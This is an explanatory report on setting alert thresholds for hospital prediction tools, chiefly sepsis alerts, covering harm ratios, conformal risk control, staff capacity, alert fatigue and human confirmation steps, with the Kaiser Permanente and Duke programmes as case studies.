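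A hospital that refuses to weigh the harms still has a threshold, and that threshold implies a ratio of harms that nobody has examined. Sadanandan (2026), in *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, reports results at the cut-off that maximises the F1 score, a combination of sensitivity and PPV, without discussing the harm from either error. Another common method maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This implies that the best risk threshold equals the prevalence. With sepsis in 3% of encounters, a miss then counts as 32 times as harmful as a false alarm, so the method selects setting B.

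The hospital can also use a range instead of an exact ratio. It can ask its clinicians for the fewest and the most false positives they would tolerate to find one true case, then see which setting is better across that range. For ADNEX, discussions with clinicians from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 tolerable false positives per true positive. Despite this wide disagreement, the model had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one throughout the range. To choose between settings A and B, clinicians only have to agree on whether the ratio is above or below 24.

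A more serious difficulty is that people can mean different things by benefit and harm. *The threshold model revisited* shows that the threshold changes greatly when doctors replace overall benefits and harms with common trial measures, such as the number of patients they must treat for one to benefit. The hospital should therefore write down what it is comparing, for example a two-minute check on a patient without sepsis against a three-hour delay in antibiotics for a patient with it.

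Net benefit also gives the first false alarm of a shift the same weight as the fiftieth, though the fiftieth may take a nurse away from someone who needs help. It is a good guide to the threshold only while staff can respond to every alert.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how to handle statistical uncertainty. Vickers and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if the difference is not statistically significant, while Hoessly recommends showing confidence bands. One month's records would put the break-even ratio for settings A and B between about 20 and 31. A hospital that believes the true ratio is 50 can choose setting B now, while one that believes it is 25 should collect more data if it can wait.

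### Adding a margin for error

A threshold that meets a safety target on past records will often miss it on new patients, because it partly fits the quirks of the past records. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, demonstrate this with a model that silences false alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm. They wanted at most 5% of the silenced alarms to be genuine. The most permissive threshold that met this limit on past alarms exceeded it on new ones in two-thirds of their runs.

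One remedy is a sensitivity floor, a minimum share of true cases that the tool must catch. As with the pass criteria for local validation, the lower end of the confidence interval has to meet the floor. Setting B catches 240 of 300 septic patients, or 80%, with a 95% interval of about 75% to 85%, so it would pass a floor of 75% but fail one of 80%. To pass the higher floor, the tool would have to catch about 253 of the 300, or 84%. With only 100 past cases, it would have to catch about 87 of them.

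*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* argues against fixed minimums. A requirement to find at least 90% of cancers, for example, can lead to very different thresholds depending on the specificity and prevalence, so it isn't based on the harms of each error. If a sensitivity of 90% meant accepting a specificity of 50%, the hypothetical hospital would find 30 more cases than in setting B but raise 2,425 more false alarms, or about 81 for each extra case. A minimum sensitivity works better as a check on the threshold calculated from the harms than as a substitute for it. If that threshold misses half of all cases, someone should re-examine the assumed harms, or the tool may not be good enough.

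Conformal risk control builds the margin into the choice of threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it keeps the expected rate of an error below a chosen limit whatever the model, and without assuming any particular distribution of scores. For missed cases, the hospital takes *n* past patients who had sepsis and chooses the highest threshold at which the number missed, *k*, satisfies:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

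With 99 past cases and a limit of 10%, *k* + 1 can be at most 10, so the threshold can miss at most 9 of those cases. The hospital sorts the 99 scores and uses the tenth lowest as its threshold. The next septic patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among the combined 100 scores. The tool misses this patient only if the new score is one of the ten lowest of the 100, which has a probability of 10%.

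The added 1 matters most in small samples. With 30 past cases, the threshold can miss at most 2, and with 9 it can't miss any. With 8 or fewer, no threshold qualifies, so the tool has to flag everyone.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible samples of past patients, but a hospital has only one sample. With 99 cases and no ties, there is a 46% chance that the true miss rate at the chosen threshold exceeds 10%, and a 6% chance that it exceeds 15%. *RetinaGuard* (2026), which applies the method to a system for reading retinal images, reports a similar spread. With a limit of 5%, the error rate averaged 4.9% over repeated random splits of the data but was 6.9% or more in a tenth of them.

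A hospital that wants more assurance can require the miss rate to stay below the limit with high probability. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes one such method, which also picks the threshold from a ranked list of past scores. For 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below 10%, the hospital could miss only 4 of its 99 past cases instead of 9. That requires a lower threshold, which would bring more false alarms.

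The hospital also needs a larger margin if it tries many thresholds, because one may pass by luck. Syed and Yasaei first compared 885 combinations of cut-offs and corrected for the number of attempts. They then ran a stricter test, which used separate data to choose a combination and to check it. Only 1 of 15 runs found a combination that met the 5% limit with 95% confidence, but 8 did when they first used the selection data to make the list much shorter.

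All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Technically, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A winter with a new virus, a change in when nurses record vital signs or a new specialist ward can break this assumption, and no calculation on the old records can detect the failure.

Even when the assumption holds, the hospital has to limit the share of true cases missed, rather than the overall error rate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, studied a model of two-year mortality in lung-cancer patients, with a rule that limited errors to 10% across all patients. After they adjusted the predictions to a group with a lower death rate, the share of patients who needed human review fell from 100% to 42.5%. The overall error rate stayed close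 to 10%, but the rule released without review 39% of the patients who went on to die. Because only 23% of the patients died, the rule could miss many of the deaths and still be right about most patients. The problem would be worse with sepsis, since a tool that flagged nobody would be wrong about only 3% of encounters.

An average error rate can also hide a higher rate on harder cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tests software that judges from video whether a surgeon has exposed the anatomy clearly enough to cut safely. With a 10% limit on false confirmations, the rate was almost exactly 10% overall but 17% to 21% on videos that experts disagreed about. Protecting the disputed cases lowered the share of safe views confirmed in time, from 33% to 11% in one version of the software.

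### Leaving the middle to a person

A hospital can also use two thresholds. The tool acts on cases above the upper one and does nothing for cases below the lower one, and a person decides the cases in between. The width of this band depends on how much a review costs and how good the reviewer is.

For a tool that would otherwise start antibiotics by itself, an unnecessary course might count as 1 unit of harm, a missed case of sepsis as 24 and the time for a review as 0.2. If the reviewer is always right and *p* is the patient's risk of sepsis, a review does less harm than doing nothing when 24*p* is more than 0.2, or above a risk of 0.8%. It does less harm than automatic treatment when 1 − *p* is more than 0.2, or below a risk of 80%. A person would therefore review nearly every patient with a meaningful risk.

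Now suppose the reviewer rejects 20% of the true cases and approves antibiotics for 10% of the patients who do not need them. The same comparison gives a band from about 1.6% to 12%. Above 12%, the reviewer's mistaken rejections do more harm than the unnecessary antibiotics that the review prevents would. These figures are invented, and few hospitals would let software start antibiotics, but the example shows that a wide band can be dangerous when the reviewer is imperfect. A hospital should therefore measure how often its reviewers are wrong before it relies on them.

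The number of patients in the band also depends on how well the tool separates cases from non-cases and how strict the error limit is. Syed and Yasaei's model keeps an alarm, silences it or defers it to a person. Without their statistical correction, it deferred about 2% of alarms when the limit allowed up to 10% of silenced alarms to be genuine, 6% at a 5% limit, and 37% at a 2% limit. *RetinaGuard* had to leave 62% of its readings to a person at a 5% limit.

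With the full correction, the simpler form of Syed and Yasaei's model silenced about 75% of the false alarms in a test set of 482 alarms, 137 of them genuine. It also silenced between one and three genuine alarms, depending on the run. The limit is easy to misread because it applies to the share of silenced alarms that are genuine, while the share of genuine alarms silenced matters more to a patient with a dangerous heart rhythm. In the larger development data, raising the limit from 5% to 10% increased the number of genuine alarms silenced from 105 to 690 of 4,323.

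Too few past cases can widen the middle band until the tool saves almost no work. When Li and colleagues set separate limits for patients who died and those who survived, the rule released fewer than 2% of the patients who died but sent 96% of all patients for human review. This was mainly because a typical calibration sample contained about seven deaths and the rule needed at least nine. Their count of human review includes urgent flags, since a clinician still has to respond to them, so a hospital that counts only the middle band will underestimate its workload.

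Wu and colleagues propose adjusting the thresholds when reviewers override the software too often. The new thresholds would first run silently and take effect only after clinicians had reviewed the results. This is sensible if the hospital also tracks missed cases, since sending reviewers fewer cases may also mean missing more true ones.

### One threshold for every group

A single threshold can catch very different shares of true cases in different groups. In the Tufts hospitals, for example, the Epic model caught a much smaller share of septic patients under 34 than of septic patients overall. The hospitals could lower the threshold for patients under 34 until the two shares matched.

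Lowering the threshold for younger patients to equalize sensitivity is a poor choice if the risks are calibrated in both groups and the harms are the same, because a single threshold would find more sepsis with the same number of checks. Suppose the threshold is a 4% risk for everyone, and the hospital lowers it to 2% for patients under 34. Checking a younger patient at 2% risk finds sepsis once in 50 times. Checking an older patient just below 4% would find it about once in 25 times, but that patient is not checked. Equal sensitivity is a reasonable aim, but it is better to pursue it with data that predict sepsis more accurately in younger patients.

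The argument fails if the same score means a higher true risk in one group than in another, because a single cut-off then treats the groups unequally. The hospital should recalibrate the scores for each group and then apply one risk threshold, which is equivalent to giving each group its own cut-off on the original score.

Separate risk thresholds are justified when the harms differ. An antibiotic that can damage the kidneys is more dangerous for someone with kidney disease, which raises both C_FP and the threshold. Wynants and colleagues accept thresholds for particular populations and treatments for this reason.

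Missing data can also justify a separate rule. About 6% of the alarms that Syed and Yasaei evaluated had no usable pulse or blood-pressure waveform. With the 5% limit, 7.5% of the silenced alarms in this group were genuine, compared with 2.9% of those with complete data. There were too few of these alarms to certify a separate threshold, but the hospital could choose never to silence them. Because the group is small, few additional false alarms would sound.

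The threshold is hardest to set for a group whose illness staff often fail to recognise. If clinicians miss sepsis more often in patients who do not speak the local language, for example, the records will contain too few cases, and a score can look well calibrated for these patients while underestimating their true risk. A lower threshold might help them, but the hospital cannot tell from the same records how much lower it should be. Clinicians would need to review a sample of these patients' notes, including notes for patients who were not treated for sepsis.

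## Adjusting the threshold to limited staff and beds

A threshold that is right for each patient can still produce more alerts than a ward has staff to answer. Suppose an alert takes six minutes to answer, including the walk to the bedside and a note in the record. The 1,150 alerts in setting A then take 115 staff hours a month, or a little under four hours a day. Setting B, with its lower threshold, produces 2,665 alerts, which take about 267 hours a month, or nearly nine hours a day, more than a nurse's eight-hour shift.

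If the hospital can spare only 115 hours, setting B finds fewer septic patients than setting A. In setting B, staff who answer alerts in the order they arrive will get through 43% of them and reach about 104 of the 240 septic patients flagged, compared with all 180 in setting A. When a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the time limit cuts setting B's net benefit from 192 to about 83 per 10,000 encounters, below setting A's 161. Singh, Shah and Vickers provide a general method for calculating net benefit when resources are limited in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*.

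The simplest remedy is a hard limit on alerts. *Partial VOROS* (2025) rules out any classifier whose true and false positives together exceed a maximum that the hospital sets. For the hypothetical hospital, the rule is:

300 × sensitivity + 9,700 × (1 − specificity) ≤ 1,150

Setting A is exactly at this limit. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that the best threshold under a fixed capacity changes with the number of patients. If a winter month brings 13,000 encounters with the same mix of patients, setting A's threshold will flag 1,495. The hospital would have to raise the threshold until it flags 8.8% of patients instead of 11.5%.

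### When unflagged patients need the same staff

A hard limit on alerts ignores the other demands on the same staff. A doctor may ask the response team to see a patient who never triggered an alert, and that visit takes time too. Chan and colleagues include these requests in their model, which has four parts:

- Each of *N* people has a level of need between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome such as sepsis, this is the chance of being a true case.
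- A person without an alert requests service, or has a clinician request it, with probability *p*₀. An alert raises this probability to *p*₀ + Δ.
- The service has *M* slots.
- If there are more requests than slots, the slots go to requesters at random. This is a rough description of first come, first served.

The aim is to serve as many true cases as possible. A poor threshold can leave slots empty or cause cannibalization, in which people with little need take slots from people with greater need.

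In their example, 100 people have needs spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the tool ranks them perfectly. Each person has a 10% chance of making a request without an alert and a 60% chance with one. Flagging the top 40% produces 24 requests from flagged people and 6 from the others. With 40 slots, 10 would stay empty, so flagging the top 60% would be better. With 10 slots, 30 people would compete for them, so flagging only the top 30% would be better. The table gives the expected results, calculated from the same assumptions.

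| Share flagged | Requests | Average need of requesters | True cases served, 10 slots | True cases served, 40 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Top 20% | 20 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Top 30% | 25 | 0.71 | 7.1 | 17.8 |
| Top 40% | 30 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 21.0 |
| Top 60% | 40 | 0.65 | 6.5 | 26.0 |
| Everyone | 60 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

Flagging too few loses more true cases here than flagging too many. With 40 slots, flagging 40% instead of 60% loses 5 of 26 true cases, while with 10 slots, flagging 40% instead of 30% loses 0.1 of 7.1.

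### The optimal threshold

Chan and colleagues prove that, for large populations, the best threshold is the lower of the capacity-matching threshold and the threshold that maximises the average need of the people requesting service. The capacity-matching threshold produces just enough requests to fill the slots. It flags a share (*M*/*N* − *p*₀) / Δ of the population, or 60% in the example with 40 slots. Flagging one more person raises the average need as long as that person's need is above the average. In the example, the average peaks when 29% are flagged, where the next person's need and the average are both 0.71.

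Sending more alerts than the service can handle can get more true cases served. If there are 10 slots and 10 requests arrive without any alerts, capacity matching would mean switching the tool off. The slots would then go to people with average need, and 5 true cases would get service. Flagging 30% produces 25 requests, 18 of them from flagged people whose average need is 0.85. These requests dilute the random ones, so about 7 true cases get service. If nobody requests service without an alert, there are no random requests to dilute, and capacity matching is optimal.

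Following this advice can take up staff time, which the basic model leaves out. Fifteen of those 25 requests go unanswered, and on a ward each may be an alert that a nurse had to read. Chan and colleagues also consider a limit on the number of alerts. The hospital then follows their rule but never flags more people than the limit permits.

The advice also depends on requests made without an alert being random. In an extension of the model, groups with greater need are more likely to make such requests, which weakens cannibalization and raises the best threshold. Hospital wards probably resemble this extension, since nurses and doctors notice many of their sickest patients without software.

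### Choosing a tool for the available capacity

The AUROC gives equal weight to every threshold, including ones the hospital would never use. In the example, the hospital should always flag at least 29% of people, so it doesn't matter how well a tool can pick out the top 5%. Chan and colleagues propose an alternative, the Operational AUC. It sets each tool to its best threshold for a given capacity, then calculates:

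(*M*/*N*) × (*p*₀ + Δ × sensitivity) / (*p*₀ + Δ × share flagged)

The term containing sensitivity is the chance that a true case requests service. Dividing *M*/*N* by the last term gives the chance that a request gets a slot. The product is the share of true cases served when all slots are full. The Operational AUC averages this share over the range of capacities the hospital expects.

If the hypothetical hospital had the request rates in the example and could serve 10% of its patients, the same expression implies that it would serve 25% of septic patients in setting A and 21% in setting B.

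### The NewYork-Presbyterian simulation

Chan and colleagues tested their rule in a simulation based on 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospital system was considering using alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model to put patients on a watch list for a physician assistant, who can check only a limited number per shift. In the simulation, a check counted as a success if the patient developed sepsis within eight hours.

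The risk scores and sepsis outcomes came from hospital records. A clinician working with the researchers supplied the other main inputs: 200 patients per shift, a 10% chance of a check without an alert and a 60% chance with one. The researchers tried capacities from 10 to 100 checks per shift and assumed the assistant chose among requests at random.

Fixed thresholds that flagged the top 20% or 40% of patients found up to 40% fewer true cases than the optimal threshold. A hospital would need about 67% more staff capacity to make up a 40% loss. The absolute loss is small because sepsis followed within eight hours of only about 0.7% of observations. A shift of 200 patients would have one or two such cases, so a 40% loss would mean about one more missed case every two shifts, which would still add up over a year.

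Epic's model had a higher AUROC (0.826) than a model the researchers trained on the hospitals' own data (0.806). But with 10 to 30 checks per shift, the locally trained model found 13.1% more true cases on average and up to 22.8% more. At higher capacities the two were almost equal. A third model had the highest AUROC, 0.854, but was no better than the locally trained model at any capacity.

It is less clear that the new rule improves much on simple capacity matching. The main text describes capacity matching as suboptimal when capacity is low, but an appendix reports almost no loss at any capacity. The appendix result is surprising because, in the model, capacity matching would send no alerts with 20 or fewer checks. The evidence therefore supports taking capacity into account more strongly than it supports this particular rule.

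The rule does not depend heavily on requests being chosen at random. When the simulated assistant gave half or all of the slots to the highest scores, the rule stayed close to the best threshold except at very low capacity, while the fixed thresholds lost up to 50%. In a separate simulation, estimating the request rates from 500 past observations reduced the benefit by less than 0.1%. That simulation covered only sampling error, and a clinician's estimate could be much further off.

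### Thresholds that move with the queue

The model so far sets one threshold for a given capacity, but the number of free beds or nurses can change within an hour. In *Optimal Targeting in Dynamic Systems*, Hu, Li and Wager (2025) prove that when decisions are made one patient at a time, the best rule is to treat a patient if the expected benefit exceeds a threshold. This threshold depends on the current state of the system, such as queue length, and equals the expected harm to later patients from using capacity now.

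Suppose a patient would gain 3 units of health from an intensive-care bed, and a sicker patient who may arrive tonight would gain 10. With six beds free, there may be a 5% chance that admitting the first patient leaves no bed for the second. The expected loss is 0.5 units, less than the gain of 3, so the first patient should get the bed. With one bed free, the chance may be 40%, and the expected loss of 4 units exceeds the gain of 3, so the bed should be kept free.

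Hu and colleagues show how to estimate these thresholds from past records, provided that at each level of crowding some patients got the treatment and similar patients did not. Their rule compares benefits, whereas most triage tools predict risk. A patient who is very likely to die may gain little from intensive care, so moving a risk threshold with occupancy follows the theory only where patients at higher risk also benefit more from treatment.

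The threshold for using a bed can also affect how many beds are free. *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020) simulates 11 thresholds for moving ward patients to intensive care before they deteriorate. The policies allow these early moves only when a bed is free. Lower thresholds could reduce deaths and time in hospital but increased intensive-care occupancy. Patients who moved early tended to have shorter intensive-care stays, which partly offset the increase.

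A hospital could use a simpler version for sepsis alerts. It might use setting B while staff are keeping up and switch to setting A when more than ten alerts are waiting. It would need to validate the tool at both thresholds.

### Should a busy ward mean fewer alerts?

Under such a rule, a patient who arrives on a crowded Friday can fail to trigger an alert even though another patient with the same risk triggered one on a quiet Tuesday. This seems unfair. If some hospitals or wards are always short of staff, their patients will always get fewer alerts.

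But a fixed threshold does not remove this unfairness. On the crowded Friday, the second patient may trigger an alert that nobody answers. *Triage of Patients Consulted for ICU Admission During Times of ICU-Bed Shortage* cites several studies in which patients were less likely to be admitted to intensive care when fewer beds were available. Raising the threshold at least reserves staff time for patients with higher scores, instead of giving it to whoever arrives first.

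More seriously, raising the threshold when the ward is busy can hide the shortage of staff and beds, because managers can count unanswered alerts but have no record of alerts the tool never sent. The hospital should therefore log every patient who would have triggered an alert on a quiet day and report these patients as unmet need. It can also set a risk level above which the tool always sends an alert, however busy the ward is.

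### What many alerts do to the people who receive them

Chan and colleagues assume that each alert has the same effect however many there are. If staff respond less often as alerts increase, a low threshold becomes less attractive. In the example with 40 slots, suppose that 60% of alerts lead to a request when the tool flags 40% of people, but only 40% do when it flags 60% of people. Flagging 60% of people would then reach 17.6 true cases, fewer than the 21 reached by flagging 40%. It would have reached 26 if staff had kept responding at the higher rate.

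The best measured evidence concerns reminders and drug alerts, not risk scores. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed almost 1.6 million alerts to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder, which would lower a 20% acceptance rate to 14%. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-point increase in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. This is a reason to mute repeat alerts, despite the risk of missing a patient who gets worse while alerts are muted.

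The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance. Responses to six new reminders also did not decline over time, as they would have if clinicians had got used to them. These findings come from comparing clinicians, not from an experiment, and clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients, although the analysis adjusted for this.

Other studies have found conflicting results. Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share overridden. They also cite a study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Part of the difficulty is that researchers mostly infer fatigue from overrides and response times, as *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* notes. A clinician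 who dismisses a false alert may be paying close attention.

Evidence from hospital wards points more consistently towards harm, though much of it relies on what staff report:

- *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. The effects were mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4.
- *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms.
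- *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a UK study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10.

### Lists, tiers and budgets

With a ranked worklist instead of a threshold, staff start with the highest-scoring patient and stop when they run out of time. *Beyond predictive metrics* simulates this for emergency department readmissions, with a provider who takes the two highest-ranked patients each day and skips anyone already chosen. If the hypothetical hospital could rank a whole month's patients at once, the choice between settings A and B would not matter, because the 1,150 highest scores would be the same in both.

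Patients arrive one at a time, and a patient whose score jumps at 03:00 cannot wait for the morning list. Worklists are therefore better for work that can wait a few hours, and *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* gives pharmacy reviews as an example. A list also needs a minimum score, or staff will check people who are well on quiet days.

Tiered alerts interrupt staff more for patients at higher risk. The hypothetical hospital could page a nurse at setting A's threshold and show the additional patients from setting B on a dashboard. This would produce 1,150 pages and 1,515 dashboard entries a month, with 60 of the entries for patients with sepsis. A dashboard doesn't interrupt staff, but they can easily overlook it.

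Chan and colleagues also simulated two tiers, assuming that a dashboard flag raises the chance of a check by 10 percentage points and a page raises it by 50. When pages were limited to 20 per shift, the best pair of thresholds triggered pages for patients with the highest scores and dashboard flags for a group below them. Putting every patient on the dashboard and using a fixed threshold for pages found up to about 60% fewer true cases. When pages were unlimited, the dashboard tier added nothing. There is less evidence from practice, since studies of tiered alerts have mostly shown that they are feasible at single sites.

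*From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) proposes that an intensive care unit set an alert budget, based on the number of alerts staff can handle, before anyone trains the model. In its illustration, a tool scores 20 patients six times a day, producing 120 scores. If 5% of scores trigger an alert and the PPV is 20%, staff get six alerts a day, of which about five need no action. A unit that will accept only two alerts a day, with at least one in three worth acting on, needs an alert rate of no more than 1.7% and a PPV of at least 33%. Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these values are not recommendations and that each unit should weigh its own workload against the harm of a missed deterioration.

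A fixed limit on alerts keeps the workload steady but lets sensitivity vary. In a week with twice as many septic patients, the tool sends the same number of alerts, so it will probably miss a larger share of those patients. The hospital should check sensitivity at that number of alerts. If it is too low, the hospital needs more staff or a better tool.

A limit on alarms also has to cover all the tools that alert the same people. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (Yuan, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) simulated alarms for nine symptoms that can worsen after cancer treatment. A 10% alarm rate seemed reasonable for each symptom, but together the nine produced at least one alarm before 35.7% of treatments. The researchers then limited the combined rate to 10%. Dividing the alarms equally left each symptom with a rate of 1.11%, which caught fewer cases. Applying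 a single risk threshold of 41% to every symptom instead produced no alarms for nausea or anxiety, because these worsened least often and their predicted risks never reached the threshold.

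## Designing the human confirmation step

Once a hospital has limited its alerts to a number that staff can handle, it has to decide what staff should do with each one. The design of the confirmation step largely determines whether a nurse makes a careful judgement about the patient or quickly clicks on an order that software has already filled in.

### Where confirmation begins and ends

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes five levels of authority that a hospital can give to clinical software. The table applies them to sepsis using invented examples.

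| Level | What the software may do | Sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Present information | Shows recent blood pressures and lactate results |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommend something | Alerts a nurse that the patient may have sepsis |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action and carry it out once a person authorises it | Fills in an order for antibiotics, which a doctor must sign |
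| A3, bounded delegated action | Act within set limits without asking about each case | Orders a repeat lactate test whenever the score reaches 25 |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt the plan | Adjusts tests and fluids throughout the stay |

At A2, the software prepares an action, and a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for that particular patient before it takes effect. At A3, people approve the rule in advance, and nobody approves individual cases as they arise. Human confirmation of a prepared action therefore happens only at A2.

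A person also decides at A1, but inattention has different effects there. A distracted doctor will probably ignore an A1 alert, which may leave a septic patient untreated, but may sign a completed A2 order, which may give antibiotics to a patient without sepsis. A hospital that adds a one-click order to an existing alert should therefore expect a different mix of mistakes.

Liu and Liu assign a level to each action in a product's workflow, not to the product as a whole. Setting a patient's urgency with the emergency triage tool that Levin and colleagues describe is an A1 action if the nurse enters the urgency herself. It would be A2 if the tool entered the urgency and the nurse only had to accept it.

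Some arrangements look like confirmation but are closer to delegation. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that Utah's AI policy office posted in November 2026. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and has the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

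- checking only a sample of outputs
- reviewing an output only after the patient has received it
- making sure that the software ran or that somebody filled in the form, but nothing more
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- giving the review to a clinician who has too many outputs, too little time or too little information.

Letting an order go ahead unless a doctor objects within ten minutes would also be A3 under Liu and Liu's definition, because a doctor who doesn't object hasn't authorised the order.

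Experts disagree about how much hospitals should delegate to AI. The Peterson Health Technology Institute argues in *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) that medicine will realise the full value of AI only if products progress to supervised and then full autonomy. Jia, Evans and Porter (2025), in *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, propose letting software act alone on a defined subset of cases and support clinicians on the rest. Liu and Liu consider greater autonomy optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks. If a sepsis tool has a PPV of 16%, letting it order a repeat blood test might be reasonable, but letting it start treatment would be hard to defend.

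### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

The Advance Alert Monitor at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, predicts which ward patients will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care within 12 hours. Clinicians at the two pilot hospitals could see the scores on their dashboards. When Kaiser expanded the programme to 19 more hospitals in Northern California, it removed the scores from those dashboards and put a remote nurse between the software and each hospital's rapid response team, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*, explain. The process has five steps:

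1. The software recalculates each patient's risk every hour and raises an alert at 8%.
2. A remote nurse reviews the patient's record and contacts the hospital's rapid response nurse.
3. The rapid response nurse, who has no regular patients to look after, assesses the patient and contacts the doctor.
4. The doctor decides whether to begin rescue treatment, move the patient to intensive care, request palliative care or do none of these.
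5. The remote nurse follows the record to make sure that the team has completed its part.

The remote nurses handle about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two a day for each hospital. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that rapid response nurses have three hours to act on an alert and record what they did, and that they comply more than 90% of the time. Kaiser assigned 4.2 full-time nursing posts to this role at each hospital, enough to keep one nurse on duty around the clock.

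Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the expansion to the 19 hospitals. Because the hospitals joined at different times, the researchers could compare patients who reached the alert threshold after their hospital had joined with similar patients who reached it at hospitals that had not yet joined, where nobody received an alert.

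| Outcome within 30 days of the alert | Programme active | Programme not yet active | Adjusted relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 15.8% | 20.4% | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Alive, out of hospital and not readmitted | 66.3% | 62.5% | 1.04 (1.02–1.06) |

The programme prevented an estimated total of about three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. There was no measured increase in deaths among patients who never triggered an alert, so attention to flagged patients did not appear to have harmed the others.

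These results are encouraging, but they do not show that the remote nurses caused the improvement. Hospitals joined partly for operational reasons, not at random, and they got the software, the remote nurses, the dedicated response nurses and better access to palliative care together. Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in vital-sign measurements or treatments that could explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture. The model's sensitivity was also only 49%, so about half of the patients who deteriorated were never flagged to a remote nurse. Kaiser Permanente still featured the programme in its 2024 nursing report (*A model of excellence*, 2025).

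### Duke's Sepsis Watch

An earlier automated warning score at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina sent alerts straight to ward nurses. It caused severe alarm fatigue and did not reduce deaths or unexpected transfers to intensive care. Duke therefore gave the alerts from Sepsis Watch, which began in the emergency department in November 2018, to its rapid response nurses.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes a design in which a nurse sees every emergency patient on a tablet, colour-coded by risk. She reviews the records of those who have sepsis or are at high risk of it, and phones the emergency doctor about each one. A patient goes on the treatment list only after the doctor independently reviews and confirms the case. The nurse then tracks whether the team completes the recommended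 treatment within three and six hours. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during the pilot an average of 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk, so the nurses would have had about 21 cases a day to discuss.

The calls did not always go smoothly. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after launch. The nurses thought the tool was accurate. The doctors trusted it less, and some complained that the calls interrupted them without telling them anything new. One said that a call reliably came about an hour after they ordered blood cultures. Local validation should look for this kind of leak, in which the tool's predictions draw on what clinicians already suspect. A nurse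 said it could take an hour or two to reach a doctor who was busy with an emergency.

The evidence on Sepsis Watch's results is much weaker than Kaiser's. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which built the tool, says compliance with the three-hour treatment standard has doubled since launch, but it cites no comparison with other hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's predictions on patients from another health system, Summa Health, but did not test the nurses' review.

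Duke has since changed the design for a newer tool that predicts any kind of deterioration. The tool went live in May 2025 and pages a nurse directly. At Duke Raleigh Hospital, the nurse reviews the record and then examines the patient, instead of phoning a doctor from elsewhere in the building. By April 2026, DIHI had counted 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays at the main hospital, nearly three per stay, even though the tool mutes repeat alerts. A study of the tool's effect on patients is under way.

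### Who confirms and who can refuse

A bedside nurse knows the patient but may be too busy to respond, while a remote nurse has time to review the record but cannot see the patient. A treating doctor can order antibiotics, but each alert interrupts other work. In TREWS, another sepsis system, the treating clinicians evaluate the alerts, while at Kaiser and Duke a nurse filters the cases and a doctor decides on treatment.

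Filtering alerts saves doctors' time, but every filter discards some true cases. Suppose a nurse at the hypothetical hospital reviews the 1,150 monthly alerts in setting A and dismisses 70% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Doctors then get 453 calls, 162 of them about patients with sepsis, so the PPV of a call is 36% instead of 16%. But the nurse also dismisses the alerts for 18 patients with sepsis, and the sensitivity of the whole process falls from 60% to 54%.

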